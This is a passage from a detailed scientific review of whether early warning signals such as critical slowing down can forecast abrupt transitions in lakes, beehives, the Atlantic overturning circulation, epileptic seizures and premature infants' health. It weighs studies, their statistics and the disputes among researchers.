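To qualify, a record had to show an abrupt break over time and a matching break when plotted against environmental conditions, which the team summarised from temperature, nitrate and phosphorus. Its values also had to cluster around two distinct levels. Only four of the 18 records qualified, each from a different lake: algae in Lake Kinneret and Lake Washington, and animal plankton in Lake Kasumigaura and Lake Monona. Neither the algae nor the animal plankton record qualified in Lake Mendota, where earlier researchers had described a regime shift.

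O'Brien and colleagues call this classification a best guess because observations alone can't prove that a lake has two stable states. A lake with a real fold would also fail the test if conditions had not eased enough to reveal hysteresis. Still, the result could explain why the warnings performed weakly in earlier field studies. If most regime shifts are not critical transitions, many of those studies tested for slowing where the theory doesn't predict it.

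The team then tested the warnings on 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. Some methods used a rolling window, as in the standard procedure, and others used an expanding window, which adds new observations without dropping old ones. The expanding-window methods give a warning when the indicator stays more than two standard deviations above its running average for at least two observations. The table gives the probability of a correct classification, with 95% credible intervals where O'Brien and colleagues report them in the main text.

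| Method | Monthly data | Yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Several series combined, expanding window | 0.59 (0.38–0.77) | 0.71 (0.47–0.87) |
| Single series, expanding window | 0.57 (0.37–0.75) | 0.67 (0.45–0.84) |
| Several series combined, rolling window | Not clearly different from 0.5 | Not clearly different from 0.5 |
| Single series, rolling window | Not clearly different from 0.5 | 0.29 (0.14–0.51) |
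| EWSNet, a neural network | About 0.41 | About 0.41 |

Every interval in the table includes 0.5, so even the best methods did not clearly beat chance. The standard rolling window did worst of all on yearly data. The comparison also favored the indicators, because the team had first chosen the ways of removing trends and seasonal patterns that worked best on the lakes with transitions. The 44 series come from the same four shifts, so they contain much less independent evidence than 44 independent series would.

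On monthly data in their original units, EWSNet, a classifier of the kind described earlier, recognised 92% of the series with a transition ahead but raised false alarms on 80% of those without one. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a transition by only 0.92/0.80, or 1.15. If 5% of lakes were going to tip, an alarm would raise the probability for a given lake to less than 6%.

When the team used the version of EWSNet that rescales all series to the same range, it recognised only 12% of the transitions, but 77% of the other series. Rescaling only changes the units, yet the network went from nearly always raising an alarm to seldom raising one. EWSNet's developers recommend retraining it on data that resemble the system of interest. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to, because they wanted to test it in general use, so a tailored version might do better. But they question whether tailoring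 is worthwhile, since anyone whose model of a lake is good enough to generate the training data might learn more from the model itself.

### Ten beehives and three tests

A warning can fail for several reasons, and a low score doesn't show which one applies. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, separated the reasons by putting honeybee colonies through three tests:

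- Can the system undergo a transition that slowing should precede?
- Can anyone detect the slowing in the data they are likely to have?
- Does the signal distinguish colonies that will collapse from colonies that will survive?

In theory, bee colonies pass the first test. In three published models, a colony shrinks as the death rate of its foraging bees rises, and reaches zero at a transcritical bifurcation. Slowing should occur near that point, though the colony should also visibly decline. Individual bees might also have two stable states of health, according to a diagram of how food, parasites and immunity affect one another. But individual bees fail the second test, because any reliable measurement of a bee's health currently kills the bee.

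For colonies, Proverbio and colleagues ran the second test on simulated data from the simplest of the three models. They set ten death rates that increased towards the critical one and checked whether variance and autocorrelation increased too. A year of data at each death rate gave no lasting significant trend, whether they sampled ten times a day or much less often. Significant trends needed about 1,600 days, more than four years. A simulated colony takes weeks to recover from a disturbance, so a year contains few independent fluctuations and more frequent readings add little.

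Mites can destroy a colony within one or two years, so a warning that takes four years to detect is useless against them. Even four years is optimistic, because the simulations left out the seasons and used four years of data at each of the ten death rates, while a real colony's death rate keeps changing.

The third test used ten real hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five were naturally infested with the mite *Varroa destructor*, and beekeepers treated the other five against it. Four of the infested colonies collapsed, and all five treated colonies survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November. Bees keep a healthy hive near 35 °C in summer, so temperature might reflect the colony's condition.

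Proverbio and colleagues measured how steadily each indicator rose, or fell in the case of average temperature, using only data available at the time. They then calculated how well these trends separated the colonies that collapsed from the survivors.

| AUC | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
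| Daily minimum temperature | Not tested | 0.48 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the colonies that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but both also rose in survivors. With daily data, a rise in variance was more typical of survivors than of colonies that collapsed. A researcher who had studied only the collapsed colonies could have reported a success. Only the mean temperature scored above 0.5 in both datasets, which fits a transcritical bifurcation.

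Ten hives are too few to show that the mean is better. With four collapses and six survivors, an indicator with no skill would often score as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 by luck. The study therefore gives no support for using variance or autocorrelation in hives, but can't rule out that they have modest value.

The mean would not have helped a beekeeper much either. Proverbio and colleagues chose the alarm level that gave the best balance of hits and false alarms, and required the signal to last at least five days. With daily data, the alarm went off in all five treated hives and missed two of the hives that collapsed. With 20-minute data, it went off in all ten hives, so it could not show a beekeeper which ones to treat. The alarms in treated hives tended to come closer to the autumn change in temperature, and they suggest that even an imperfect alert a month early could be useful if it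 led to preventive action.

Several factors may explain the poor scores. Temperature did not reliably track the number of bees, and in some hives it stayed steady while the colony shrank. Every colony weakens towards winter, including those that survive it. The fluctuations already resembled red noise before the autumn change, so the usual shift towards slow fluctuations could only be small. Some abrupt changes in the indicators also coincided with work on the sensors.

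### Ranking sites instead of dating collapses

Researchers who still find the indicators useful have two main replies to these results. The first is that combining several variables helps. The theory supports this, because a set of species is more likely than any single one to capture the direction in which the system is losing stability. In the study of nine lakes, the most consistent indicator combined all the series for algae or animal plankton into one estimate of how slowly the group was recovering. On yearly data, it correctly classified 70% of the series with a transition ahead and 52% of those without one.

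The improvement is small in practice. An alarm from this indicator multiplies the odds of a transition by 0.70/0.48, or about 1.5, which would raise a probability of 5% to about 7%. Dakos and colleagues see promise in combining slowing with other evidence, such as falling body size in a population under stress, but note that few studies have compared indicators systematically. Without such comparisons, nobody knows which ones add new information.

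The second reply is to stop trying to predict individual collapses. Marten Scheffer, who led the 2009 review, told Resource that a shift can never be predicted because chance plays a part. He said his group now calls the statistics "indicators of resilience", because they can show whether a system is becoming weaker or stronger. Dakos and colleagues similarly propose "resilience maps", which rank similar ecosystems by how slowly they recover. A conservation agency with money to protect only ten of a hundred forests could use such a map to choose them, without knowing whether or when any of the hundred would collapse.

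O'Brien and colleagues also favour measuring stability, which matters to a lake's manager even if the lake has no second state to tip into. They point to newer methods that estimate a community's stability from how its species affect one another, without assuming that the community stays close to equilibrium. One of these methods identified vulnerable periods in a fish community.

Ranking is a more modest goal than prediction, but it has its own difficulties. A grassland regrows faster than an old forest, so its autocorrelation may be lower even if it is in more danger. Scheffer has also warned that temperature differences can change how fast an ecosystem recovers without making it weaker. A useful map therefore has to compare sites of the same kind in similar climates.

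Extreme weather can also make the indicators misleading, because it alters the fluctuations analysts use to calculate them. The Amazon rainforest, for example, has had three "1-in-100-year" droughts since 2005. Dakos and colleagues suggest calculating the same indicators for the weather. If rainfall shows the same trend as the vegetation, the rainfall may be causing it. This check works only if the ecosystem doesn't affect the weather, but the Amazon forest produces part of its own rain.

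The field studies above don't settle whether these indicators can rank sites by resilience. Judged by AUC, which measures ranking, variance and autocorrelation ranked the beehives no better than chance. But that test used trends within each hive, while a resilience map compares the level of an indicator between sites. A direct test would rank many similar forests by estimated recovery speed before a drought, then check whether the slowest lost more trees or took longer to regrow.

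## Is the Atlantic overturning circulation giving a warning?

There is only one Atlantic overturning circulation, and nobody has ever measured it tipping. Any warning has to come from a single record, because there are no others of its kind to rank it against.

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water loses heat to the air, becomes dense enough to sink in the seas around Greenland, Iceland and Norway, and flows back south at depth. The AMOC moves about 17 million cubic metres of water per second. Its collapse would change the climate far beyond the Atlantic, and Europe would be particularly exposed.

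### Why salt could give it two states

The northward flow brings salt, which makes the northern water denser. Denser water sinks more readily, and this sinking keeps the flow strong. The same feedback can weaken the circulation when rain and meltwater dilute the northern water. Less of it then sinks, so less salt arrives from the south and the water becomes even fresher.

The oceanographer Henry Stommel showed in 1961 that this feedback can produce two stable modes. A simplified version of his model has two boxes of water, one southern and one northern, with a fixed temperature difference between them:

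q = 1 − s and ds/dt = F − |q|s

Here q is the strength of the flow and F is the supply of fresh water to the north. The variable s is how much saltier the south is than the north, scaled so that at s = 1 the salt difference cancels the effect of temperature on density. The term |q|s represents the flow mixing the boxes, which evens out their salt.

For F below 0.25, the model has a stable northward flow with a recovery rate of √(1 − 4F). As F rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the flow falls from 0.89 to 0.72 and the recovery rate falls from 0.77 to 0.45. At F = 0.25, the flow is 0.5 and the recovery rate is zero. This point is a fold. Beyond it, the flow reverses and settles near −0.21, and it stays reversed even if F returns to 0.2.

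*Atlantic overturning*, a review of observations, acknowledges that it is unclear whether the real ocean can flip like this. Researchers have made the circulation collapse in many models by adding fresh water. But *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2026) notes that none of the latest generation of climate models (CMIP6) showed an abrupt collapse this century in the last assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The models do agree that the circulation will weaken until 2100.

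### Temperature in place of a direct record

Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* (2025) cites an estimate that detecting a decline takes 29 to 67 years of such measurements, which would be between 2033 and 2071. Detecting a change in the recovery rate could take much longer. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found that variance and autocorrelation gave up to 250 years' warning of a simulated collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

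Researchers therefore use "fingerprints", which are older measurements that should vary with the circulation. The most common is the surface temperature of the subpolar gyre, a rotating current south of Greenland, minus the global average. A weaker circulation brings less heat to this region, and the region has cooled while most of the world's oceans have warmed.

However, the gyre has its own dynamics and may have its own tipping point. In *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre*, Emirzade, Ajagun-Brauns and colleagues (2026) checked the usual fingerprints in five climate models, where the true strength of both currents is known. The fingerprints correlated only weakly with either current and did not capture changes in the recovery rate of either, which is a serious problem for early warning.

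Emirzade and colleagues then trained a statistical model to infer each current from temperature and salinity across the whole Atlantic. In simulations of 1850–2014, the new fingerprints followed the overturning much better, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.89. Their correlation with the overturning's recovery rate varied more, from 0.18 in one climate model to 0.74 in another.

### From slowing to a date

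In 2021 Niklas Boers reported critical slowing down in eight temperature and salinity fingerprints of the circulation, and concluded that it had lost stability over the last century. Chen and Tung (2023), in *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, objected that much of the salinity dataset contained no actual observations in its early decades. Filling such gaps with values near a long-term average would make the early fluctuations look too small, and variance would then rise simply because ships and floats took more measurements later.

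Chen and Tung also argued that two of the fingerprints had the wrong sign, so they did not show a decline. That objection affects only the claim that the circulation has weakened, because reversing a record's sign does not change its variance or autocorrelation. They added that extrapolating the loss of stability would have put the collapse at 2020 or earlier.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, made the extrapolation their main aim. Their fingerprint was the gyre's monthly temperature from 1870 to 2020, minus twice the global average, because they estimated that global warming heats this region about twice as fast as the world as a whole. They calculated a date as follows:

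1. Assume that conditions were constant until some year, and have since moved in a straight line towards a fold.
2. Estimate the recovery rate in a moving window and square it, so that its path to a fold is a straight line.
3. Find the starting year and window length that fit best. These were 1924 and 55 years.
4. Extend the fitted line until the square reaches zero, which happens in 2057.

They also fitted the fold equation directly to the whole record, choosing the values that made the observations most probable. This gave a date of 2065. They then simulated 1,000 records from the fitted equation and estimated the date again from each, which gave a 95% interval of 2037–2109.

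The interval is accurate only if the equation is right, because that equation generated all 1,000 records. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge that other mechanisms would increase the uncertainty, and that the collapse might be only partial. The date also depends heavily on how they removed global warming from the temperature record.

| Global average subtracted | Estimated year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
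| Once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Twice | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

They subtracted it twice because this best matched a separate estimate, in which the circulation weakened by about 3 million cubic metres per second between 1957 and 2004. Any doubt about that decline is therefore also a reason to question the subtraction.

The estimated recovery times also raise doubt. The line fitted in step 4 implies about four months in 1924 and seven months in 2020, which seems very short for a current that is one of the slower parts of the climate system. The monthly temperatures may mostly reflect how the sea surface responds to the weather.

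The published interval for a collapse has also changed. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's preprint of April 2023 gave 2034–2128. Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* reported that the version that made headlines that July put the collapse "as early as 2025 and no later than 2095". In 2024 Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen posted updated code after finding two coding errors, and the journal published an *Author Correction* in August 2025. The article now gives 2037–2109.

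Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues argued in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (2024) that extrapolation cannot reliably date a collapse, even if the circulation is approaching a tipping point. They questioned the modelling assumptions it depends on, and in their conference abstract they also pointed to changes in how much of the ocean was measured and how the gaps were filled. Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues responded directly to the 2037–2109 estimate in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time* (2026).

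*Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions the assumption of a fold, arguing that it is unclear whether the collapses seen in simulations are true jumps between two stable states, since some could be temporary responses. The critics have the stronger argument about dates, because one reasonable change to the fingerprint moves the estimate by 58 years even if the equation is right.

### The dispute in 2026

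A signal that can't be used to date a collapse might still show that the circulation is losing stability. Boers (2026), in *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation in historical CMIP6 simulations*, looked for critical slowing down in simulations of 1850–2014 from 27 climate models. None showed it in the gyre temperature index, although the observed index does. Boers interprets this as support for a real change in the ocean. The models include many other influences on North Atlantic temperature, and if none of these produced slowing in the simulations, the observed slowing probably came from the overturning.

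This argument by elimination is reasonable but has two gaps. The models may omit or underestimate some other cause, and several of them fail to reproduce the observed cooling south of Greenland. Simulated temperatures also have no missing data, so the comparison can't rule out that changes in measurement caused the observed slowing.

Models may also differ from observations because they make the circulation too stable. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) found slowing in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic in both, but the simulated signal matched the observed one only when warming exceeded the Paris Agreement's goal. The paper attributes this mismatch to the models' excess stability.

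Experts at a workshop in June 2026 were more sceptical. The 61 participants came from 11 countries and specialised in oceans, climate and dynamical systems. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they broadly agreed that statistical signals such as critical slowing down are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. They were concerned about false positives, and thought the signals provide too little information without a deeper physical understanding of the ocean. The report is a preprint that summarises expert opinion, not a new test of the signals.

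Boers's inference and the workshop's verdict are compatible, because evidence can be informative without being reliable enough for an alarm. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the circulation is losing stability, and judges the observed slowing to be twice as likely if it is losing stability as if it is not. The slowing should then raise their estimate to 33%, which is a substantial change, but they should still think the circulation is probably not losing stability. Nobody knows the real likelihood ratio, because there is no set of similar oceans on which to measure how often the signal is wrong.

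Boers's results show why false positives are a concern. In some models, a few runs showed significant slowing in the strength of the overturning while others under the same historical conditions did not, and the real ocean provides only one run. *Destabilization of Earth system tipping elements* (2025), a summary by the Planetary Security Initiative, reports another risk described in a 2025 review by Boers and colleagues. Slowing in one part of the climate can spread to a connected part, so a less stable gyre could make the overturning look less stable too.

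Evidence from simulated collapses is also inconclusive. Unlike the study by Boulton and colleagues, *Deep ocean early warning signals of an Atlantic MOC collapse* (2014) found that variance and lag-1 autocorrelation gave no warning before a collapse in model year 874. A less common indicator, based on kurtosis, gave a signal in year 738. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse in a more detailed climate model and found that the statistical signals depended on which part of the record they analysed.

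The most contentious point at the workshop was whether the circulation has already weakened. RealClimate (2025), a blog by climate scientists, defends an estimate, based on sea surface temperatures, of about 15% weakening since the late nineteenth century. Emirzade and colleagues' new fingerprints do not confirm a substantial weakening in recent decades, though they don't rule out a loss of stability. The workshop's participants agreed that the record of direct measurements is still too short to separate human influence from natural variation. A weakening would not by itself show that a collapse is near, since a current can weaken without losing stability.

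### A warning from the Gulf Stream

Some researchers look for physical changes specific to this circulation instead of relying on general statistics. Van Westen and colleagues proposed tracking how much fresh water the overturning carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary. In their simulation, this transport reached a minimum before the circulation collapsed.

A newer proposed warning sign is the path of the Gulf Stream, the strong surface current that leaves the American coast near Cape Hatteras, North Carolina. A deep current, part of the overturning's southward return flow, passes beneath it there. As the deep current moves over the sloping sea floor, it helps steer the Gulf Stream away from the coast. When the deep current weakens, the Gulf Stream can move farther north before turning east.

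In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) simulated a collapse of the Atlantic overturning in an ocean model detailed enough to represent the Gulf Stream realistically. They slowly increased the fresh water entering the North Atlantic. Over the first 392 years, the Gulf Stream just east of Cape Hatteras drifted 133 kilometres north. It then jumped another 219 kilometres in two years. The overturning began to collapse about 25 years later.

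The jump would be easy to spot by satellite, without decades of data. But 219 kilometres is near the top of the range. Van Westen and Dijkstra found an average shift of 153 kilometres when they compared other pairs of years before and after the jump, which is still more than five times the typical year-to-year variation.

Satellite measurements show that the Gulf Stream has moved north at the same place by about 0.16 degrees of latitude, or 18 kilometres, per decade since 1993. Van Westen and Dijkstra regard this as indirect evidence that the overturning is weakening. But natural variation produced similar trends in their simulation centuries before the collapse, so the drift alone is a weak warning. The recent drift is more notable because the Gulf Stream is now about as far north as it was in the simulation shortly before the jump.

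The indicator has appeared before only one simulated collapse. The simulation also kept winds and air temperatures fixed, and added fresh water without warming the climate. Maya Ben-Yami, who led the 2024 critique of collapse dates, said in Live Science's *Early warning indicator hidden within the Gulf Stream could signal the collapse* (2026) that the Gulf Stream might jump without a collapse following. She also said that under faster change the 25 years of warning could shrink to "almost nothing".

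In the simulation, the supply of fresh water grew by only 300 cubic metres per second each year, so it rose by 7,500 in the 25 years between the jump and the start of the collapse. If the supply grew ten times as fast and the collapse still began after the same increase, the warning would come two and a half years ahead.

### The pace of warming

Other simulations suggest that the speed of change also affects whether the circulation collapses, which resembles rate-induced tipping. According to Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat* (August 2026), a group that includes Dijkstra found that the circulation kept its strength beyond 5 °C of warming when carbon dioxide rose slowly, but could tip at 2 °C when emissions stayed at today's level or higher. Dijkstra explained that slow warming gives the deep ocean time to adjust.

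If the finding holds, there is no single temperature that the world must stay below to keep the circulation safe. The finding also adds to the case against dating a collapse from past temperatures. The date would depend on how fast emissions rise or fall from now on, whereas Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's estimate assumes that the approach to the fold continues at a constant pace.

### A false alarm in simulated sea ice

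The workshop's concern about false positives has a precedent in climate research. In 2015 Till Wagner and Ian Eisenman simulated the loss of Arctic summer sea ice in an idealised climate model that has no tipping point. The ice disappeared smoothly with warming, yet the autocorrelation of its summer area rose, although the variance fell.

A change in heat storage can produce this pattern. Let T be a deviation in temperature, c the heat capacity of the surface and k the strength of the processes that restore its normal temperature:

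c dT/dt = −kT + random pushes

The recovery rate is k/c, where k is the strength of the restoring processes and c is the thermal inertia. For pushes of constant strength, the variance is proportional to 1/(kc). Open water has more thermal inertia than an ice-covered surface, so c increases as the ice retreats. If k is 0.5 and c doubles from 1 to 2, lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.61 to 0.78 and the variance halves, even though the restoring processes have not weakened.

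Requiring both indicators to rise would have avoided this false alarm. But Wagner and Eisenman showed that a similar mechanism can raise both with no relevant tipping point ahead, so the rise of both in the Atlantic temperature record could still be a false alarm.

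## Can epileptic seizures and sudden deterioration in hospital be forecast?

A person with epilepsy may have hundreds of seizures, so researchers can study many transitions in the same system, which they can't do with the Atlantic circulation. They can also check how often a signal appears when no seizure follows.

### Two routes into a seizure

Brain cells excite one another, and in a seizure this feedback keeps large groups of them firing together. Several mathematical models of epilepsy treat normal activity and seizure as two stable states. The control parameter is excitability, meaning how readily the cells respond to a stimulus. If rising excitability brings the brain to a fold, where the normal state disappears, the brain should recover more slowly from small disturbances before the seizure.

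Alternatively, a sudden disturbance can push the brain over the hilltop while the normal valley still exists, perhaps without any warning.

Lepeu, van Maren and colleagues (2024) showed in *The critical dynamics of hippocampal seizures* that the second route is possible even in a healthy brain. In mice without epilepsy, they used pulses of light to stimulate cells in and around the hippocampus, where many human seizures start. About five seconds of pulses was typically enough to cause a seizure. The mice needed 97% more stimulation after a sedative that lowers excitability, and 17% less after a small dose of a drug that raises it. The distance to the threshold therefore changed with excitability, as it should near a fold. In one patient with epilepsy, a sedative increased the electrical stimulation needed to cause a seizure from two seconds to four.

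### Thousands of seizures in fourteen people

*Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility* (Maturana, Meisel and colleagues, 2020) makes the strongest claim that warning signs precede natural seizures. It uses recordings from an earlier trial of an implanted seizure-warning device with 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain, near the presumed source of the seizures. The recordings cover 14 patients, 2,871 seizures and more than 7,000 days.

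Maturana and colleagues found that autocorrelation rose to a peak and then fell sharply around the start of seizures in 13 of the 14 patients, which they attribute to a critical transition. But they compared the peak during the seizure with a baseline five minutes before it, so this result may partly reflect the seizure itself.

The slower changes are more relevant to forecasting. In nine patients, autocorrelation and variance rose over tens of minutes to hours before the first seizure of a cluster. But in four patients, most seizures came while both signals were falling.

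Both signals also followed cycles. Every patient had a strong daily rhythm, and some had rhythms lasting from 3 to 30 days. Seizures tended to come at a particular point in a patient's cycles, usually while the signals were rising. Maturana and colleagues used this pattern to build a forecaster that estimated seizure risk from the current phase of the short and long cycles in autocorrelation, variance and the rate of epileptic spikes, which are brief abnormal discharges between seizures.

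They tested one version that used the whole record and another that used only past data and learned from each new seizure. The table compares them with the original trial of the device.

| | Seizures during high-risk periods | Time spent in high risk |
|---|---|---|
| New forecaster, whole record | 84% | 8% |
| New forecaster, past data only | 77% | 9% |
| Original trial, training phase | 72% | 31% |
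| Original trial, advisory phase | 58% | 25% |

The comparison with the original trial is rough, because the studies defined high risk differently and the trial used only part of the data. Still, catching 77% of seizures in 9% of the time is far better than chance. Seizures occurred about 0.4 times a day across the group, so these averages imply roughly one seizure for every seven hours of high risk. A patient might reasonably avoid swimming or driving during those hours. But the system updated its risk level only two to four minutes ahead, which leaves little time for a drug to work.

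The forecasts are weaker evidence for critical slowing down than they appear. They used the phase of each cycle, so they could work equally well for someone whose seizures always came as autocorrelation fell. Maturana and colleagues say the long cycles were probably the main reason the forecasts improved on earlier methods. They suggest that in the four exceptional patients the daily cycle might control whether the brain has a seizure state to tip into. That would be consistent with the theory, but allowing this explanation makes so many patterns consistent with the theory that the forecasts hardly test it.

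### No slowing before 105 seizures

Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz had reached the opposite conclusion in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019), using recordings from patients who had electrodes implanted for a few days before surgery. They calculated variance and autocorrelation in windows of about 20 seconds, then compared the values before seizures with those at other times. They tried pre-seizure periods of four hours, two hours, one hour and half an hour, and left out the hour after each seizure began.

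To test significance, the researchers shuffled the intervals between each patient's seizures to create 19 sets of false seizure times. An electrode passed only if its indicator distinguished pre-seizure periods from other periods better with the real seizure times than with any false set. About one in seven electrodes passed, and most of those showed faster, not slower, recovery before seizures. After further checks, slowing remained in only two or three of the 28 patients, at 1–2% of their electrodes.

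The two studies used very different data:

| | Maturana and colleagues | Wilkat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14 | 28 |
| Seizures | 2,871 | 105 |
| Average recording per patient | About 17 months | About 3 days |
| Electrodes | Near the presumed source of seizures | About 30% in or near the source |
| Main comparison | Phase of daily and longer cycles | Values up to 4 hours before seizures and at other times |

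Maturana and colleagues argue that earlier negative studies looked only at seconds to minutes, while the signals change over hours and days. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Wilkat and colleagues examined up to four hours before seizures. However, a three-day recording is too short to capture a ten-day cycle. Maturana and colleagues add that brain signals are unstable in the weeks after electrodes are implanted, which is when hospitals make such recordings.

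The choice of comparison also matters, because if seizures come halfway up a cycle, the indicators are near their average then, and comparing their values would show nothing unusual. Wilkat and colleagues also tested how fast the indicators were changing, which should reveal a rising phase, and found much the same result. The long cycles therefore most plausibly explain the difference, but they also make the signal less like the gradual approach to a fold that the theory describes.

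*Assessing criticality in pre-seizure single-neuron activity of human epileptic cortex* (2021) also found no evidence of the predicted change before seizures, using recordings of individual neurons. The researchers had set out their hypotheses in a grant proposal and deliberately did not search for other indicators afterwards, so this result is less likely than most to reflect selective reporting.

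### Falling asleep

Wilkat and colleagues found that daily rhythms, including sleep and waking, accounted for much of the variation in their indicators. They noted that there was only weak evidence at the time that falling asleep is itself a critical transition. Li, Ilina and colleagues have since made a stronger case for this in *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic* (2025), using scalp recordings from more than 1,000 people.

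The study described each six-second stretch of brain activity with 47 measurements, such as the strength of different brain waves. It treated each stretch as a point in 47-dimensional space and calculated its distance from the point reached at sleep onset. On average, the distance stayed fairly stable until about ten minutes before sleep, then dropped abruptly. A fold model fitted the average curve closely and put the tipping point 4.5 minutes before sleep onset. Autocorrelation and variance rose before the tipping point.

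The model fit individuals much less closely than the group. Among 603 people who slept steadily and whose data it could fit, it explained 69% of the variation on average, compared with 96% for the group curve. A good fit also doesn't prove that two stable states exist, since a steep but smooth response can look similar. Because the analysis centred on people who did fall asleep, it provides little evidence of how often the same rise occurs in someone who stays awake.

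Li and colleagues also predicted people's progress into sleep in real time, with an average accuracy above 95%. They measured how far each person was from their usual sleep-onset point, which stayed similar from night to night. The forecast therefore relied on the average state rather than on detecting slower recovery.

If brain activity does slow down before sleep, a seizure alarm based on autocorrelation could give a false warning every time its user became drowsy.

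### Testing the brain with small pulses

Lepeu and colleagues also tested whether small pulses reveal the brain's excitability better than natural fluctuations do, using mice given a sedative, a drug that raises excitability, or salt water as a control. A classifier identified the condition 83% of the time from a quarter of a second of activity after a pulse. It was right 76% of the time when it used several statistics from four seconds of undisturbed activity, and about 50% of the time when it used any one of those statistics alone. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

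They then gave eight mice enough of the stimulating drug to cause seizures and kept testing them with identical pulses. The responses grew slightly from about ten minutes before a seizure, and in the last four minutes they were 54% larger than normal. This is good evidence of a loss of stability, but the experimenters knew that a seizure was coming. Smaller doses also enlarged the responses without causing seizures, so an alarm would need to distinguish a moderate increase from a dangerous one.

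Laiou, Kraljevic and colleagues (2025), in *Seizure forecasting by tracking cortical response to electrical stimulation*, tested the idea in eight patients. They delivered a pair of pulses every five minutes for about a day and used the variance and autocorrelation of activity recorded after the pulses to forecast each patient's first seizure. The forecasts caught 88% of seizures, with warnings active 14% of the time. This is an improvement over chance of 0.74 (0.88 minus 0.14), compared with 0.54 when using activity recorded before the pulses.

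Those figures rest on only eight seizures. Laiou and colleagues also tried several time windows, and only activity about four to five seconds after the first pulse worked well in most patients. Variance rose clearly in four patients and autocorrelation tended to rise in the other four, although simple slowing should raise both. In the five patients with enough data for a test that used no future information, the score fell to 0.59 with pulses and 0.34 without, which suggests that stimulation still helped but the original scores were too high.

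### Forecasting without knowing the future

Forecasts that depend on cycles are especially prone to using later data by accident. To find a given day's position in a ten-day cycle, an analyst usually smooths the record with data from before and after that day. A live system has only the earlier data. If it averages the previous five days, its estimate lags by about two and a half days, a quarter of the cycle, so it can place the cycle halfway up when the cycle is already at its peak.

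*Seizure forecasting with epilepsy cycles* (2026) measures how much this lag worsens forecasts in 18 patients with implanted devices. The table gives results for hourly forecasts.

| | With future data | Past data only |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUC | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Time in warning | 35% | 60% |
| Patients with forecasts better than chance | 89% | 72% |

In the 2026 study, daily forecasts that used only past data were no better than chance for any patient. *Seizure forecasting* (2023), a review, cites a retrospective study in which 24-hour forecasts beat chance in 66% of people. The 2026 result suggests that such retrospective studies overestimated how well forecasts would work for a patient. It doesn't overturn the result of Maturana and colleagues, who also used only past data but forecast just minutes ahead and combined spikes with other signals. However, nobody had yet shown those forecasts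 to a patient.

Prospective tests remain small. *Forecasting seizure likelihood from cycles of self-reported events and heart rate* (2023) reports a mean AUC of 0.77 in a blinded test, where forecasts beat chance for four of six participants. Its daily forecasts did similarly well, so useful ones may be possible with other data. But people miss some of their own seizures, and six participants are too few to settle whether seizures can be forecast this way.

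Current trials will show patients their forecasts. UCSF's *Epilepsy Cycles Longitudinal Monitoring to Inform Personalized Seizure-risk Estimation* describes a double-blind trial with an expected 14 participants. They will receive a daily risk estimate from a device already in their brain, and the researchers will withhold it at random times. This should help distinguish how accurate the forecasts are from whether patients benefit from having them. The trial excludes people whose seizures the system forecasts poorly during training, so a good result would apply only to a selected group. The Mayo Clinic plans a trial in 12 people with a sensor under the scalp and wearable devices, according to FindATrial's *Seizure forecasting with subscalp EEG and wearables to guide epilepsy treatment*.

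Karoly, Stirling and colleagues (2026), in *Seizure forecasting*, conclude that few forecasts for patients have yet been validated prospectively or approved by regulators. They also warn that people may rely too much on a low-risk reading. This concern is justified, since even when Maturana and colleagues tested their forecaster on past data, 15% of one patient's seizures occurred in periods it rated as low-risk.

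Detecting a seizure after it has started is much easier than forecasting one. HealthDay's *EpiWatch App Has High Sensitivity for Detecting Tonic-Clonic Seizures* (2026) describes a watch app that detected 46 of 47 convulsive seizures in hospital, typically 31.5 seconds after they began, with one false alarm every 12.4 days. At that rate, someone who has one such seizure a month would get more than two false alarms for each real one. But the app can summon help, which may save a life, whereas a forecast has to come early enough for the person to change their plans.

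### Heart rate in premature infants

Hospital monitoring has a large randomised trial of a warning, which epilepsy research lacks. Premature infants are prone to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and their heart rate often changes before they look ill. *Mortality Reduction by Heart Rate Characteristic Monitoring in Very Low Birth Weight Neonates* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) tested whether showing staff a warning score based on these changes would help. A computer calculated the score for all 3,003 infants, in nine intensive care units, but staff could see it for only a randomly chosen half.

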